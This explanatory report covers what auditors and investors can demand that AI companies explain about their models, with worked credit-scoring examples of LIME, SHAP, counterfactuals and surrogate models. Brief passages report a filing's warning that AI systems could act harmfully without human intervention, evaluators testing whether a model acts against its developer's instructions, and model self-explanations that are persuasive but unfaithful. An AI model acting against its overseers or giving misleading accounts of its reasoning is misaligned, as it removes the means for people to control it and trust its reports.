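# What Auditors and Investors Can Reasonably Require AI Companies to Explain About Their Models

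## What counts as an explanation of an AI model, and who asks for one?

An explanation of an AI model is an account, in terms a person can follow, of why the model produces the outputs it does. Bank supervisors want one before they trust a credit model, and loan applicants want one when they are refused. Now that developers of the most capable models are offering shares to the public, investors want explanations too, as do the auditors they partly rely on. But a company that builds a large model usually cannot explain it fully, even to its own engineers. What outsiders can reasonably ask for depends on what they mean by "explain" and on the decision the explanation has to support.

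### What a trained model is

A model is a calculation that turns inputs into outputs using parameters, which are numbers that nobody chooses by hand. The developer starts with arbitrary values, then repeats the same steps many times: run the model on examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shift each parameter slightly to reduce the error.

Take an imaginary lender whose credit model has three inputs: an applicant's yearly income, existing debt and number of missed payments. In the simplest version, training produces one parameter for each input, and the model computes

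score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 4 × missed payments

with income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars. The lender approves any application that scores above zero. Someone who earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and has missed one payment scores 8 − 6 − 4 = −2, so the lender refuses. The reason is plain to see. An extra $10,000 of debt costs every applicant three points, and without the missed payment this applicant would have scored 2 and got the loan.

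An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. A short decision tree, which sorts cases by a few if-then rules, is one example. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites work suggesting that people can grasp only about seven rules or nodes. A tree with thousands of branches is therefore hard to follow as a whole, even if each branch is simple.

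The second example company is a frontier developer, a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. Its products are language models, which take in text and compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The model itself is a neural network, made of a stack of layers. In outline, each unit in a layer adds up the numbers from the layer before, weighted by parameters, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum and passes the result on. These intermediate results are called activations. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, has 175 billion parameters, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

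The developer has all of those parameters and can record every activation, so in a narrow sense it can answer "why did the model write that?" by replaying the arithmetic. But the replay is billions of unlabeled multiplications, and the parameters no longer have fixed effects. The lender, for example, could add a single non-linear unit to its formula that outputs debt minus income when debt is larger and zero otherwise. Extra debt would then hurt some applicants more than others, and nobody could state its effect without knowing the applicant's income. A person can keep track of one such unit, but in a language model the effect of any parameter depends on the activations that reach it, which depend in turn on a vast number of other parameters and on the whole input text.

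The term "black box" covers two separate problems. The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), an international technical specification, distinguishes a closed box, from which an outsider can obtain only outputs, from an opaque box, whose workings are unintelligible even to someone who can see them. The draft says that millions of parameters are not usually intelligible, so more access solves only the first problem. Participants in a Singapore discussion that Chen (2024) wrote up in *AI Governance Roundtable #2* likewise said that sending users all the parameters does not help them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that models with published parameters remain hard to assess. They also blame the random draw of tokens, but this is a lesser obstacle, because a developer can record the draw or switch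 it off, which makes the answer largely repeatable but no easier to explain.

Developers do not dispute much of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, states that how and why general-purpose models behave in certain ways "is often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly). Predicting behaviour is different from explaining it afterwards, but a model's many interacting parameters make both difficult.

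### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

A company is transparent when it tells the relevant people about its data, its tests and the known limits of its model. Interpretability is a property of the model itself: a model is interpretable if people can understand it without a separate explanation. An explanation is something that a person or a piece of software produces for an audience. If the model is not interpretable, the explanation has to be post-hoc, meaning that it is produced after training. A company can provide either transparency or explanations without the other. A developer could publish hundreds of pages on how it built and tested a language model without explaining any of the model's answers, and a lender could give a refused applicant the correct reason while keeping its training data secret.

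Official usage is less consistent, and some definitions conflict. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards agency, transparency answers "what happened", explainability answers "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability answers "why". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use the last two terms the other way round, and say so. A draft NIST taxonomy (2021) had defined all three differently again, with transparency, for example, concerning whether a model's output is enough to judge compliance. The EU AI Act's *Recital 27* makes explainability part of transparency. The final ISO/IEC specification, published in September 2025, notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for whatever enables a given human audience to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour.

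A contract or shareholder resolution that calls for an "explainable" model sets no definite requirement unless it states the question the explanation must answer.

For an auditor, the ISO/IEC draft's less noticed distinction between a rationale and a justification probably matters more than any of these. A *rationale* identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a *justification* gives information sufficient to reach the same decision, whether or not it played any part. Both count as explanations under the draft. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network and tells an applicant, "We refused you because of a missed payment." The missed payment might be a good ground for refusal, but the network might have produced the low score almost entirely from the applicant's debt. The explanation would then have low faithfulness, the technical term for how closely an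 explanation matches what the model computes.

Under the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, an explanation mostly concerns a single outcome. It might give the main factors, the data or logic behind the result, or the reason two similar-looking cases ended differently. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is broader. It lists six types of explanation, covering rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Each has an outcome-based part, about one decision, and a process-based part, about how the organisation designed and governed the system. Under this broader definition, a frontier developer that cannot explain why its model gave an answer can still explain other things, such as who approved the release and what tests were done beforehand.

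### Who asks, and what each must decide

An auditor of financial statements gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its position fairly. A model matters to this auditor when it is used to produce a number in the accounts. At the lender, the credit scores feed an estimate of how many loans will go unpaid, and that estimate reduces reported profit. The auditor needs to know whether the model's predictions are accurate across the whole loan book, so the reason for one refusal is of little use. At the frontier developer, the auditor mostly examines revenue, computing contracts and possible legal claims, and could probably sign off the accounts without knowing why the language model answers as it does.

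A technical auditor assesses whether the model itself meets a stated standard, such as a limit on how far approval rates may differ between men and women. A safety evaluator often has a less settled standard to work with. The evaluator tries to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon or would act against its developer's instructions, and the findings inform a decision to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. ISO/IEC lists "AI evaluator" and "AI auditor" as separate stakeholders, although one firm can do both jobs.

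Shareholders rely mainly on public documents to decide whether to buy, hold or sell, and how to vote. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares in October 2026, risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Shareholders can learn from such a warning that a model might cause losses, but not how the model works, which most of them may not need to know. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* treated misbehaving models as an operational risk that grows as the models gain autonomy and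 affects investors through legal liability and tighter regulation.

Someone who wants to buy the whole company, or a bank thinking of lending to it, has to decide only whether to go ahead, at what price and on what terms. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, either can walk away from a private negotiation unless the company opens its records. The buyer will want to know whether the model is worth owning, while the bank cares mostly about whether anything in it could stop the company from repaying.

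Supervisors already treat investors and auditors as more demanding audiences than the general public. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, examined explainability in greater depth where a firm had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, the supervisor or an audit firm. FINMA looked at what drove an AI application's results and how the application behaved under different conditions.

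### Five uses of explanation in policy

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) shows most clearly how much the purposes of explanation can differ, by working through five laws, proposals and guidelines.

The most exact demand comes from US credit law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its detailed rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. Lawmakers wanted applicants to be able to correct errors or improve their credit, and they expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons. The official commentary gives a sample method, which is to list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Suppose the average applicant to the imaginary lender earns $50,000, owes $15,000 and has 0.25 missed payments.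 These figures score 10, −4.5 and −1 points, while the refused applicant scores 8, −6 and −4. The shortfalls are 2, 1.5 and 3, so the notice would list missed payments first and income second. This calculation is quick for a weighted sum but harder for an opaque model. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose stance had shifted with its political leadership, said that a lender could not be excused because its technology was too complicated to understand, and it doubted that explanations drawn from an approximate model would be accurate enough.

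Explanation served a different purpose in SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that US bank regulators issued in 2011. The guidance was non-binding, and its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that people independent of a model's builders should have the skill and standing to criticise it. An explanation that proves nothing by itself can still help them as one piece of evidence among several. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. According to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak, the new guidance covers AI models except generative and agentic ones. If the imaginary lender were a large bank, the guidance would cover its credit model but not a language model it bought from the frontier developer.

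O'Shaughnessy's third case is a 2021 Colorado law on unfair discrimination in insurance, which required insurers to give the state regulator a general description of why and how they used outside consumer data. The regulator had a small staff to oversee hundreds of insurers and probably lacked the resources to judge anything more technical. In the fourth case, the explanation serves as evidence in court. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive would have let judges order companies to disclose documentation and logs. In some cases, it would also have required them to presume that a company's proven fault caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. O'Shaughnessy doubted that an explanation of a model could settle such a case, because it rarely shows that the model caused a particular injury.

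The last case is a 2019 Idaho law that requires disclosure but no explanation. It covers tools that estimate whether a defendant awaiting trial will reoffend or miss a court date. All documents, data and records behind these tools must be open to public inspection, and developers cannot withhold them as trade secrets. The disclosures were meant for defence lawyers, researchers and watchdogs, who would have to work out their own explanations. The original bill also banned biased tools, but legislators could not agree on what that meant. Once the ban was removed, the disclosure rules passed almost unanimously.

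O'Shaughnessy concludes that researchers' explanation techniques are often too complex, uncertain and narrow for policymakers, who find it easier to demand broad disclosure. Five cases chosen for variety cannot show how common each use is, and none has an investor as its audience. But they suggest a trade-off that investors will also face. Regulation B, which had the most precise requirement, pushed lenders towards simpler models, whereas Idaho's legislators could demand everything on file because they did not require anyone to interpret it.

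### Three meanings of "level"

People who ask for a certain "level" of explanation may mean any of three things, one of which is scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, and perhaps for similar cases, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over all the inputs it is meant for. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that customers usually want local explanations, and that developers, validators and regulators care more about global ones.

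Access to a model also varies in depth. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's parameters, activations and architecture.

"Level" can also refer to the strength of assurance, meaning how much confidence the auditor's conclusion justifies. One proposal for frontier developers defines four such grades, called AI Assurance Levels. A higher grade usually requires deeper access, but access alone is not enough. An auditor with every parameter of a language model and only a week to study them may be able to certify very little, while one who can only query the lender's three-input model could still test it on thousands of past applicants and report with some confidence on how it treats them.

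## How do surveys of the field classify explanation methods?

Researchers have named many explanation methods and keep publishing new schemes for classifying them. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, knew of six such schemes from 2021 alone. Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found only three distinctions common to them: whether the explanation is part of the model or produced afterwards, whether the method works on any kind of model, and whether it explains one output or the whole model. Other surveys also classify methods by whether the recipient can ask for more explanation and by the form of the explanation.

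### The main axes

Surveys usually classify methods first by the stage at which the explanation arises. The imaginary lender's formula is interpretable by design, whereas a neural network in its place would need post-hoc explanations. Speith notes that a very large decision tree might need them too. Researchers disagree about whether simple models predict less accurately. Many assume they do, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Speith cites, argues that interpretable models can solve most problems well if developers have enough time and expertise.

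A model-agnostic method works on any kind of model because it only compares inputs with outputs. A model-specific method relies on the structure of one kind of model, such as the layers of a neural network.

Speith mentions a scope between local and global, called the cohort. A cohort explanation would suit an auditor who wants to know how the lender's model treats applicants under 25, which is hard to learn from an explanation of one refusal or a description of the whole model.

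*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes static explanations, which do not change in response to feedback, from interactive ones, which let recipients ask for more detail or a different type of explanation until they are satisfied. Most of the literature concerns static explanations.

An explanation method may output a rule ("refuse if debt exceeds $30,000"), a score for each input, an example such as a similar past applicant, or text. The form of the output partly determines who can use it. Speith reports that Vilone and Longo consider numbers better suited to experts than to laypeople.

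*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which covers models that analyse images of tissue, treats stage, applicability and scope as independent, although most methods in that field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. A company that promises "a post-hoc explanation" has therefore specified the stage but not the applicability or scope.

### Schemes for different readers

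Arya and colleagues at IBM Research designed a small decision tree so that non-specialists could find a method by answering questions. It accompanies AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit with eight explanation algorithms. The user first chooses between a static and an interactive explanation, then between explaining the data and explaining the model. For a model, the next choices are local or global, then directly interpretable or post-hoc, and finally the form of the output. A question mark at the end of a branch means the toolkit has no method for it.

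A bank loan example illustrates the tree. A loan officer checking an approval follows the branches for local and post-hoc explanations to "samples", and sees earlier applicants who resemble the approved one. A refused applicant's path ends at "features", where a method identifies what would have to change for the loan to be approved. A bank executive cares more about the model's overall behaviour, so that path leads to a surrogate, a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The example doesn't include an outside auditor or shareholder. An auditor would often have the same question as the executive, but unlike the auditor, the executive can order staff to run the method.

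The tree also has a branch for self-explaining models, which output a reason along with each decision. If past loan officers wrote down their reasons, the toolkit can train a model to predict both the decision and the reason. Arya and colleagues point out that such a model is not necessarily interpretable, and nothing guarantees that the predicted reason drove the decision. The applicant might get what ISO/IEC's draft calls a justification without getting a rationale.

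*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) first groups methods by the type of explanation they produce and the type of data they work on. Data type matters because an importance score looks different for a table (a number beside income or age), an image (a map of influential pixels) and a sentence (highlighted words). The survey then labels each method as built-in or post-hoc, global or local, and model-agnostic or model-specific. It favours methods with usable software and runs several of them on the same data.

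*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) merges the categories of more than 50 earlier surveys into the broadest of these schemes. The scheme follows the steps of building an explanation system: defining the problem, choosing the explanation method, then measuring how good its explanations are. It classifies methods by properties such as the data they require, their dependence on the model's internals and the number of times they have to query the model. It is probably the most useful of the three schemes for writing a technical requirement, but also the hardest for a newcomer to use.

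### Where the surveys disagree

Some of the disagreements are only about names. LIME fits a simple model around one case, and the surveys that Speith compared describe it as a surrogate model, an explanation by simplification or a feature-importance method. All three labels are accurate. Counterfactuals present a changed case that would have had a different result. One survey classifies them as local explanations and another as examples, and both classifications are correct.

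The surveys by Bodria and colleagues and by Schwalbe and Finzel also contradict each other on at least four well-known methods, which could mislead someone planning an audit. For example, Bodria and colleagues list TREPAN, which imitates a model with a decision tree, as model-specific, while Schwalbe and Finzel list it as model-agnostic, probably because they define the terms differently. Bodria and colleagues call a method model-specific if it can explain only one type of model, and they describe TREPAN as a tool for neural networks. Schwalbe and Finzel call a method model-agnostic if it doesn't need access to the model's internals, and TREPAN needs only the model's outputs. Their definition is the relevant one for an auditor without access to the internals.

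Definitions do not explain every classification. Bodria and colleagues list layer-wise relevance propagation as model-agnostic, yet the method works only by tracing an output back through a neural network's layers. Schwalbe and Finzel mark the contrastive explanations method as model-agnostic, but Arya and colleagues, who recommend it for the refused applicant, treat it as a white-box method in their own software.

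The fourth conflict concerns SHAP, software that calculates Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. Schwalbe and Finzel classify it as local, but Bodria and colleagues list it as both local and global because users can also pool the values from many cases. They add that only one of SHAP's five versions is model-agnostic, while the others suit particular kinds of model. A contract that requires "SHAP values" should therefore name the version.

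The table below classifies six methods by these differences. "Model-agnostic" here means a method needs no access to the model's internals. All six methods are static in their usual form.

| Method | Stage | Model-agnostic? | Scope | Output | Least that the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short decision tree | By design | No, the tree is the model | Global; one path through it is local | Rules | The tree itself |
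| LIME | Post-hoc | Yes | Local | Score for each input | Queries |
| Shapley values | Post-hoc | In the general version | Local; global if pooled | Score for each input | Queries and reference data |
| Counterfactuals | Post-hoc | In some versions | Local | Example | Queries; internals for some versions |
| Surrogate tree | Post-hoc | Usually | Global | Rules | Many queries and realistic inputs |
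| Probe on activations | Post-hoc | No | Usually global, for one concept | Score for the concept's presence | Activations and labelled examples |

Schwalbe and Finzel disagree slightly with Speith about the first row. They count every interpretable model as model-specific, whereas Speith applies the distinction only to post-hoc methods.

### What surveys of language models keep and change

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) keeps the local category, including older methods that score inputs, such as LIME and SHAP. It adds three kinds of local explanation that depend on a model's ability to write. The model can explain its answer in ordinary language, set out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought), or retrieve documents and draw on them in its answer. The survey drops the main divisions between agnostic and specific methods and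 between built-in and post-hoc ones.

A language model that explains itself resembles the self-explaining loan model and has the same weakness. Atakishiyev and colleagues warn that the language model's explanation is generally a story produced to convince the reader, with no verifiable connection to the internal computation. They have similar doubts about chains of thought.

The global category changes more. Atakishiyev and colleagues largely equate it with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its outputs. In the older sense, a global explanation describes a model's behaviour across all inputs, which an account of a mechanism does not necessarily do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that most current methods for finding such mechanisms account for one specific token, which makes their results local in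 the older sense. A surrogate tree is global in that sense, yet producing one doesn't require examining the model's internals. An auditor who asked a frontier developer for "a global explanation" could therefore receive a study of a single token, and the developer could cite a respectable survey to justify it.

The survey by Barez and colleagues, which appeared in November 2026, orders methods mainly by the strength of their evidence instead of the old axes. Behavioural tests establish what a model does. Input scores and probes help locate the relevant information, but usually only by correlation. Mechanistic methods change something inside the model to find out what causes an output. The survey covers LIME and SHAP only briefly, because they identify which inputs matter without showing the computation that leads from input to output. It gives much more space to methods that translate activations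 into text and to methods that trace a behaviour back to training examples. Schwalbe and Finzel had already included the latter.

This order is an improvement for auditors because it indicates how strong a conclusion each kind of finding can support. It also defines the field more broadly. Barez and colleagues count benchmarks and other behavioural tests as a family of interpretability methods, but a benchmark score would not have counted as an explanation under any of the three older schemes.

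Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, keep the division between built-in and post-hoc methods but define built-in more loosely. They call a design intrinsically interpretable if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. This definition includes models with side channels, which let information bypass the interpretable parts, and mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their modules. Nobody could follow the whole calculation of a large model of this kind the way an applicant can follow the lender's formula. A model described as "intrinsically interpretable" in a frontier developer's documents may therefore be much harder to follow than a credit-scoring model described the same way.

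No single scheme has replaced the older ones. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) keeps scope and stage as two of its four axes, while *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts methods by the architecture of the language model they explain. According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), most techniques in use are post-hoc, and researchers tend to emphasise local explanations because individual predictions are easier to inspect and validate. That ease does not make local explanations the right evidence for an auditor who has to judge the whole model.

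### What an outsider still has to find out

The label "model-agnostic" comes closest to indicating whether outsiders could run a method themselves, but it suggests that queries are enough when often they are not. Schwalbe and Finzel note that many methods need a model's continuous score. If the lender's website returns only "approved" or "refused", LIME in its usual form would require grey-box access. A surrogate tree needs a great many queries, which the lender might limit to stop applicants from searching for the answers that win approval. To build one, an auditor would also need realistic applications to send, which the lender has on file but a shareholder does not.

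Probes are harder for outsiders to use because they require access to a model's activations. Barez and colleagues point out that people who use a model as a black box often cannot obtain these. If a frontier developer keeps its model closed, only its own staff and any auditor it admits can run a probe, and investors can at most read a report of the result.

Schwalbe and Finzel list measures for checking the quality of an explanation, such as fidelity, which compares a surrogate's outputs with those of the original model. But their table classifying more than 50 methods includes neither fidelity nor the number of queries.

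Methods with the same labels can also give conflicting explanations. Bodria and colleagues applied two post-hoc, model-agnostic, local scoring techniques to the same prediction about a person's income. Both ranked age and occupation as the most important factors in favour of a high income, but the person's sex raised the prediction according to one and lowered it according to the other. The labels don't indicate that an outsider would need to change the inputs and run the model again to investigate the difference.

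A short decision tree is its own explanation, so the explanation matches the model by definition. Even then, an outsider has to verify that the company makes its decisions with the tree it disclosed.

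## What does a local explanation show, and what does a global one show?

A local explanation shows why a model made a particular decision. An auditor usually wants a global explanation, to find out whether the model follows a rule it should not. An accurate explanation of either kind can still leave the other question unanswered.

Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with a new model that gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and it approves anyone who scores at least 0.65. The model has three yes-or-no inputs: high income, low debt and an address in a particular postcode. Everyone starts at 0.3. High income adds 0.3, low debt adds 0.1 and living in the postcode adds 0.1. Applicants who have a high income and live in the postcode get a further 0.2. Assume also that 20% of applicants have high incomes, half have low debt, half live in the postcode, and the three inputs are independent.

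| High income | Low debt | Favoured postcode | Score | Decision | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.30 | Refuse | 20% |
| No | Yes | No | 0.40 | Refuse | 20% |
| No | No | Yes | 0.40 | Refuse | 20% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | Refuse | 20% |
| Yes | No | No | 0.60 | Refuse | 5% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.70 | Approve | 5% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.90 | Approve | 5% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | Approve | 5% |

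One applicant, Ana, has all three advantages and scores 1.00. Another, Ben, has a high income, but his debt is high and he lives outside the favoured postcode, so he scores 0.60 and the lender refuses him.

For a model this small, the table is a complete explanation, both local and global. A real credit model may have dozens of inputs with many possible values each, so its table would be too large to print or read. The methods below are substitutes for such a table.

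### Explaining one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which assumes that even a complicated model is roughly simple close to any one case. The software makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by removing some of Ana's advantages, and runs the model on each copy. It gives the copies weights that shrink with their distance from the original. Then it fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. Formally, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

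L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the lender's model, x is Ana's case and z is an altered copy of it. The list z′ describes that copy with a one for each advantage it keeps and a zero for each it loses. The weight πₓ(z) measures how close z is to x, so L is the total error of the simple model g, with nearby copies counting most. Ω penalises complexity and might limit g to a handful of inputs. A common weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.

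LIME's explanation depends on σ, which someone has to choose. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that only copies with one change matter, LIME assigns 0.5 to Ana's income, 0.3 to her postcode and 0.1 to her low debt, because those are the amounts her score would fall if she lost each advantage alone. If all eight combinations count equally, the figures are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The narrow version also implies a score of 0.10 for an applicant with no advantages, when the model's actual score is 0.30. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that an explanation can be faithful near one case without being faithful elsewhere. They also noted that the software can estimate how well the simple model fits the altered copies, and an auditor who receives a LIME explanation should ask for that estimate. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the explanation involves several sources of uncertainty.

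Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of SHAP. The calculation needs a reference, which in this example is an applicant with no advantages. Let v(S) be the score when the inputs in group S have Ana's values and the rest have the reference's values. With d inputs in total, the Shapley value of input i is

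φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The formula looks worse than it is. Imagine turning the reference applicant into Ana one input at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the score changes when input i switches. The Shapley value is the average of those changes. Ana's postcode adds 0.1 if it switches before her income and 0.3 if it switches afterwards. Each happens in half of the orders, so the postcode's value is 0.2. By the same reasoning her income gets 0.4, and her low debt always adds 0.1. The values sum to 0.7, the gap between the baseline of 0.30 and her score of 1.00.

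Much of SHAP's appeal comes from a theorem. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties. The contributions add up to the prediction, a missing input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before. For a model that is a weighted sum, each Shapley value is the input's weight times its difference from the average. For the applicant whom the lender's original formula refused, this gives −2 for income, −1.5 for debt and −3 for the missed payment. The sample method in the US credit rules produced the same shortfalls, so the two methods give the same result for a simple enough model.

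But the theorem guarantees a unique answer only after someone has defined v, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this choice is often the most consequential in the calculation. If the reference is an applicant just like Ana who lives elsewhere, her postcode gets 0.3 and everything else gets zero. Another version of v drops the fixed reference and averages over real applicants who share the known values. This version can credit an input that the model never uses. Suppose a model used only income, and everyone in the favoured postcode had a high income while nobody outside it did. Income and postcode would then share the credit equally. An auditor who wants to know what the model itself uses should probably insist on the version that swaps in reference values, because it always gives an unused input zero.

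Counterfactuals skip the division of credit altogether. The standard example in Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a case x′, the software minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired score and d measures how far x′ is from the real case x. The software keeps raising λ until the new score is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by the amount that input typically varies, so that a change of one dollar does not count the same as a change of one missed payment.

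An obvious counterfactual for Ben is that with low debt he would have scored 0.70 and got the loan. This is true, and he can act on it. But he would also have scored 0.90 with his existing debt if he lived in the favoured postcode. If the lender sends him only the counterfactual about debt, he has no reason to suspect that his address mattered.

Wachter and colleagues point out that if the nearest counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data known to produce models biased against black students. For two black students, the counterfactual that led to an average predicted grade changed both the exam score and the student's race. For three white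 students it changed only the exam score, so anyone who read just those three explanations would have missed the bias.

Anchors are if-then rules that fix a decision regardless of the other inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) described an early version in *Nothing Else Matters* and judged each rule by its precision and coverage. Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the original case, and coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies. Their software added one condition at a time, testing the rule on sampled cases, until it had a short rule that met a precision target such as 95%. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the current aim as finding the rule with the widest coverage among those that very probably meet the target.

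For Ana, the rule "high income" has a precision of only 75%, because the model refuses people like Ben. Adding either "low debt" or "favoured postcode" raises precision to 100%. Each of these two-part rules covers 10% of applicants, so the software could return either one, but only the second would alert an auditor to the postcode.

Anchors have an advantage over LIME because each rule specifies the cases it applies to. In tests on models made of 400 decision trees, just two anchors covered 65% of cases in a dataset on incomes and 81% in one on hospital readmissions.

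### Describing the whole model

The most direct global method is to build a surrogate. The auditor runs the original model on many realistic inputs, trains a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate its outputs, and reads the tree. For the lender, the shortest useful surrogate is "approve if income is high, otherwise refuse". It gives the same decision as the model for 95% of applicants, which most people would call high fidelity. But it leaves out the postcode, and the 5% it gets wrong are all people in Ben's position, who would have got the loan at another address. A slightly longer tree would include the postcode. An auditor should therefore ask where a surrogate fails as well as how often.

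Partial dependence measures how the average prediction changes with one input. To apply it to the postcode, the auditor scores every applicant as if they lived in the favoured postcode, scores them again as if they lived outside it, and compares the two averages. The score changes by 0.1 for low-income applicants and by 0.3 for high-income ones. Because 80% of applicants have low incomes, the average difference is 0.14.

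*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) objected that an average of this kind can obscure differences between individuals, and proposed drawing a separate line for each case. The lender's plot would then show two bundles of lines, one three times as steep as the other. Effects in opposite directions are a worse problem because, as *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) notes, they can cancel out. If living in a certain postcode raised the scores of half the applicants by 0.2 and lowered the rest by 0.2, the partial dependence plot would show no effect.

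*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) showed that partial dependence can also become unreliable when inputs are correlated. Giving every applicant a high income creates some very unlikely combinations of income and other details, and the training data may contain no similar cases. Apley's alternative, the accumulated local effects plot, adds up small changes in the prediction among cases whose actual values are nearby, so it avoids these combinations.

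Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input. The auditor shuffles one column of the data, such as postcode, so that each applicant gets a random other applicant's value, and records how far accuracy falls. This requires the true outcomes, such as who repaid, as well as the model's predictions. At the lender, the postcode can change the decision only for people with high incomes and high debt, who make up 10% of applicants. Shuffling would give about half of them a different postcode from their own, so roughly 5% of all decisions would change and accuracy could fall by at most five percentage points. The postcode would look unimportant, even though it determines the decision for everyone in that 10%. The result also may not apply to the lender's next model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) shows that models that predict about equally well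 can rely on the same input to very different degrees.

Companies that already compute local explanations often just average them to get a global one. For applicants who live in the favoured postcode, the postcode's Shapley value is 0.1 if their income is low and 0.2 if it is high. Since 80% have low incomes, the average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. No applicant has a value of 0.12, and the average mostly reflects people for whom the postcode changes no decision. It also differs from the 0.14 that partial dependence gave for the same postcode in the same model. Neither number is wrong; they differ because Shapley values assign half of the joint bonus to income, whereas partial dependence counts all of it as an effect of changing the postcode.

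An average can even be zero for an input that matters. Many scientists discard inputs whose average absolute SHAP value is small, but *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can be a mistake. It constructs a function on ring-shaped data whose output clearly depends on both inputs, although one input's SHAP value is exactly zero at every data point. This is possible because SHAP runs the model on mixtures of real cases, which may not resemble any real case, and the model's outputs for these mixtures can cancel an effect that is present in the real data. An easy remedy is to shuffle every column of the data separately and compute the SHAP values on the shuffled data. A small average then does justify dropping the input. An auditor who receives a chart of average SHAP values as evidence that a model does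 not use sex or postcode should ask whether the company took this step.

In their LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues suggested another way to use local explanations, which is to show people a small, varied set of cases that together represent the model. This preserves differences that an average would remove, but it still depends on the set including someone like Ben.

### Why one scope cannot stand in for the other

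If the lender's policy is that postcode must never affect a score, Ana's Shapley values are enough to prove a breach, because her postcode contributed 0.2. A single local explanation can therefore show that the model follows a forbidden rule, provided the explanation is faithful.

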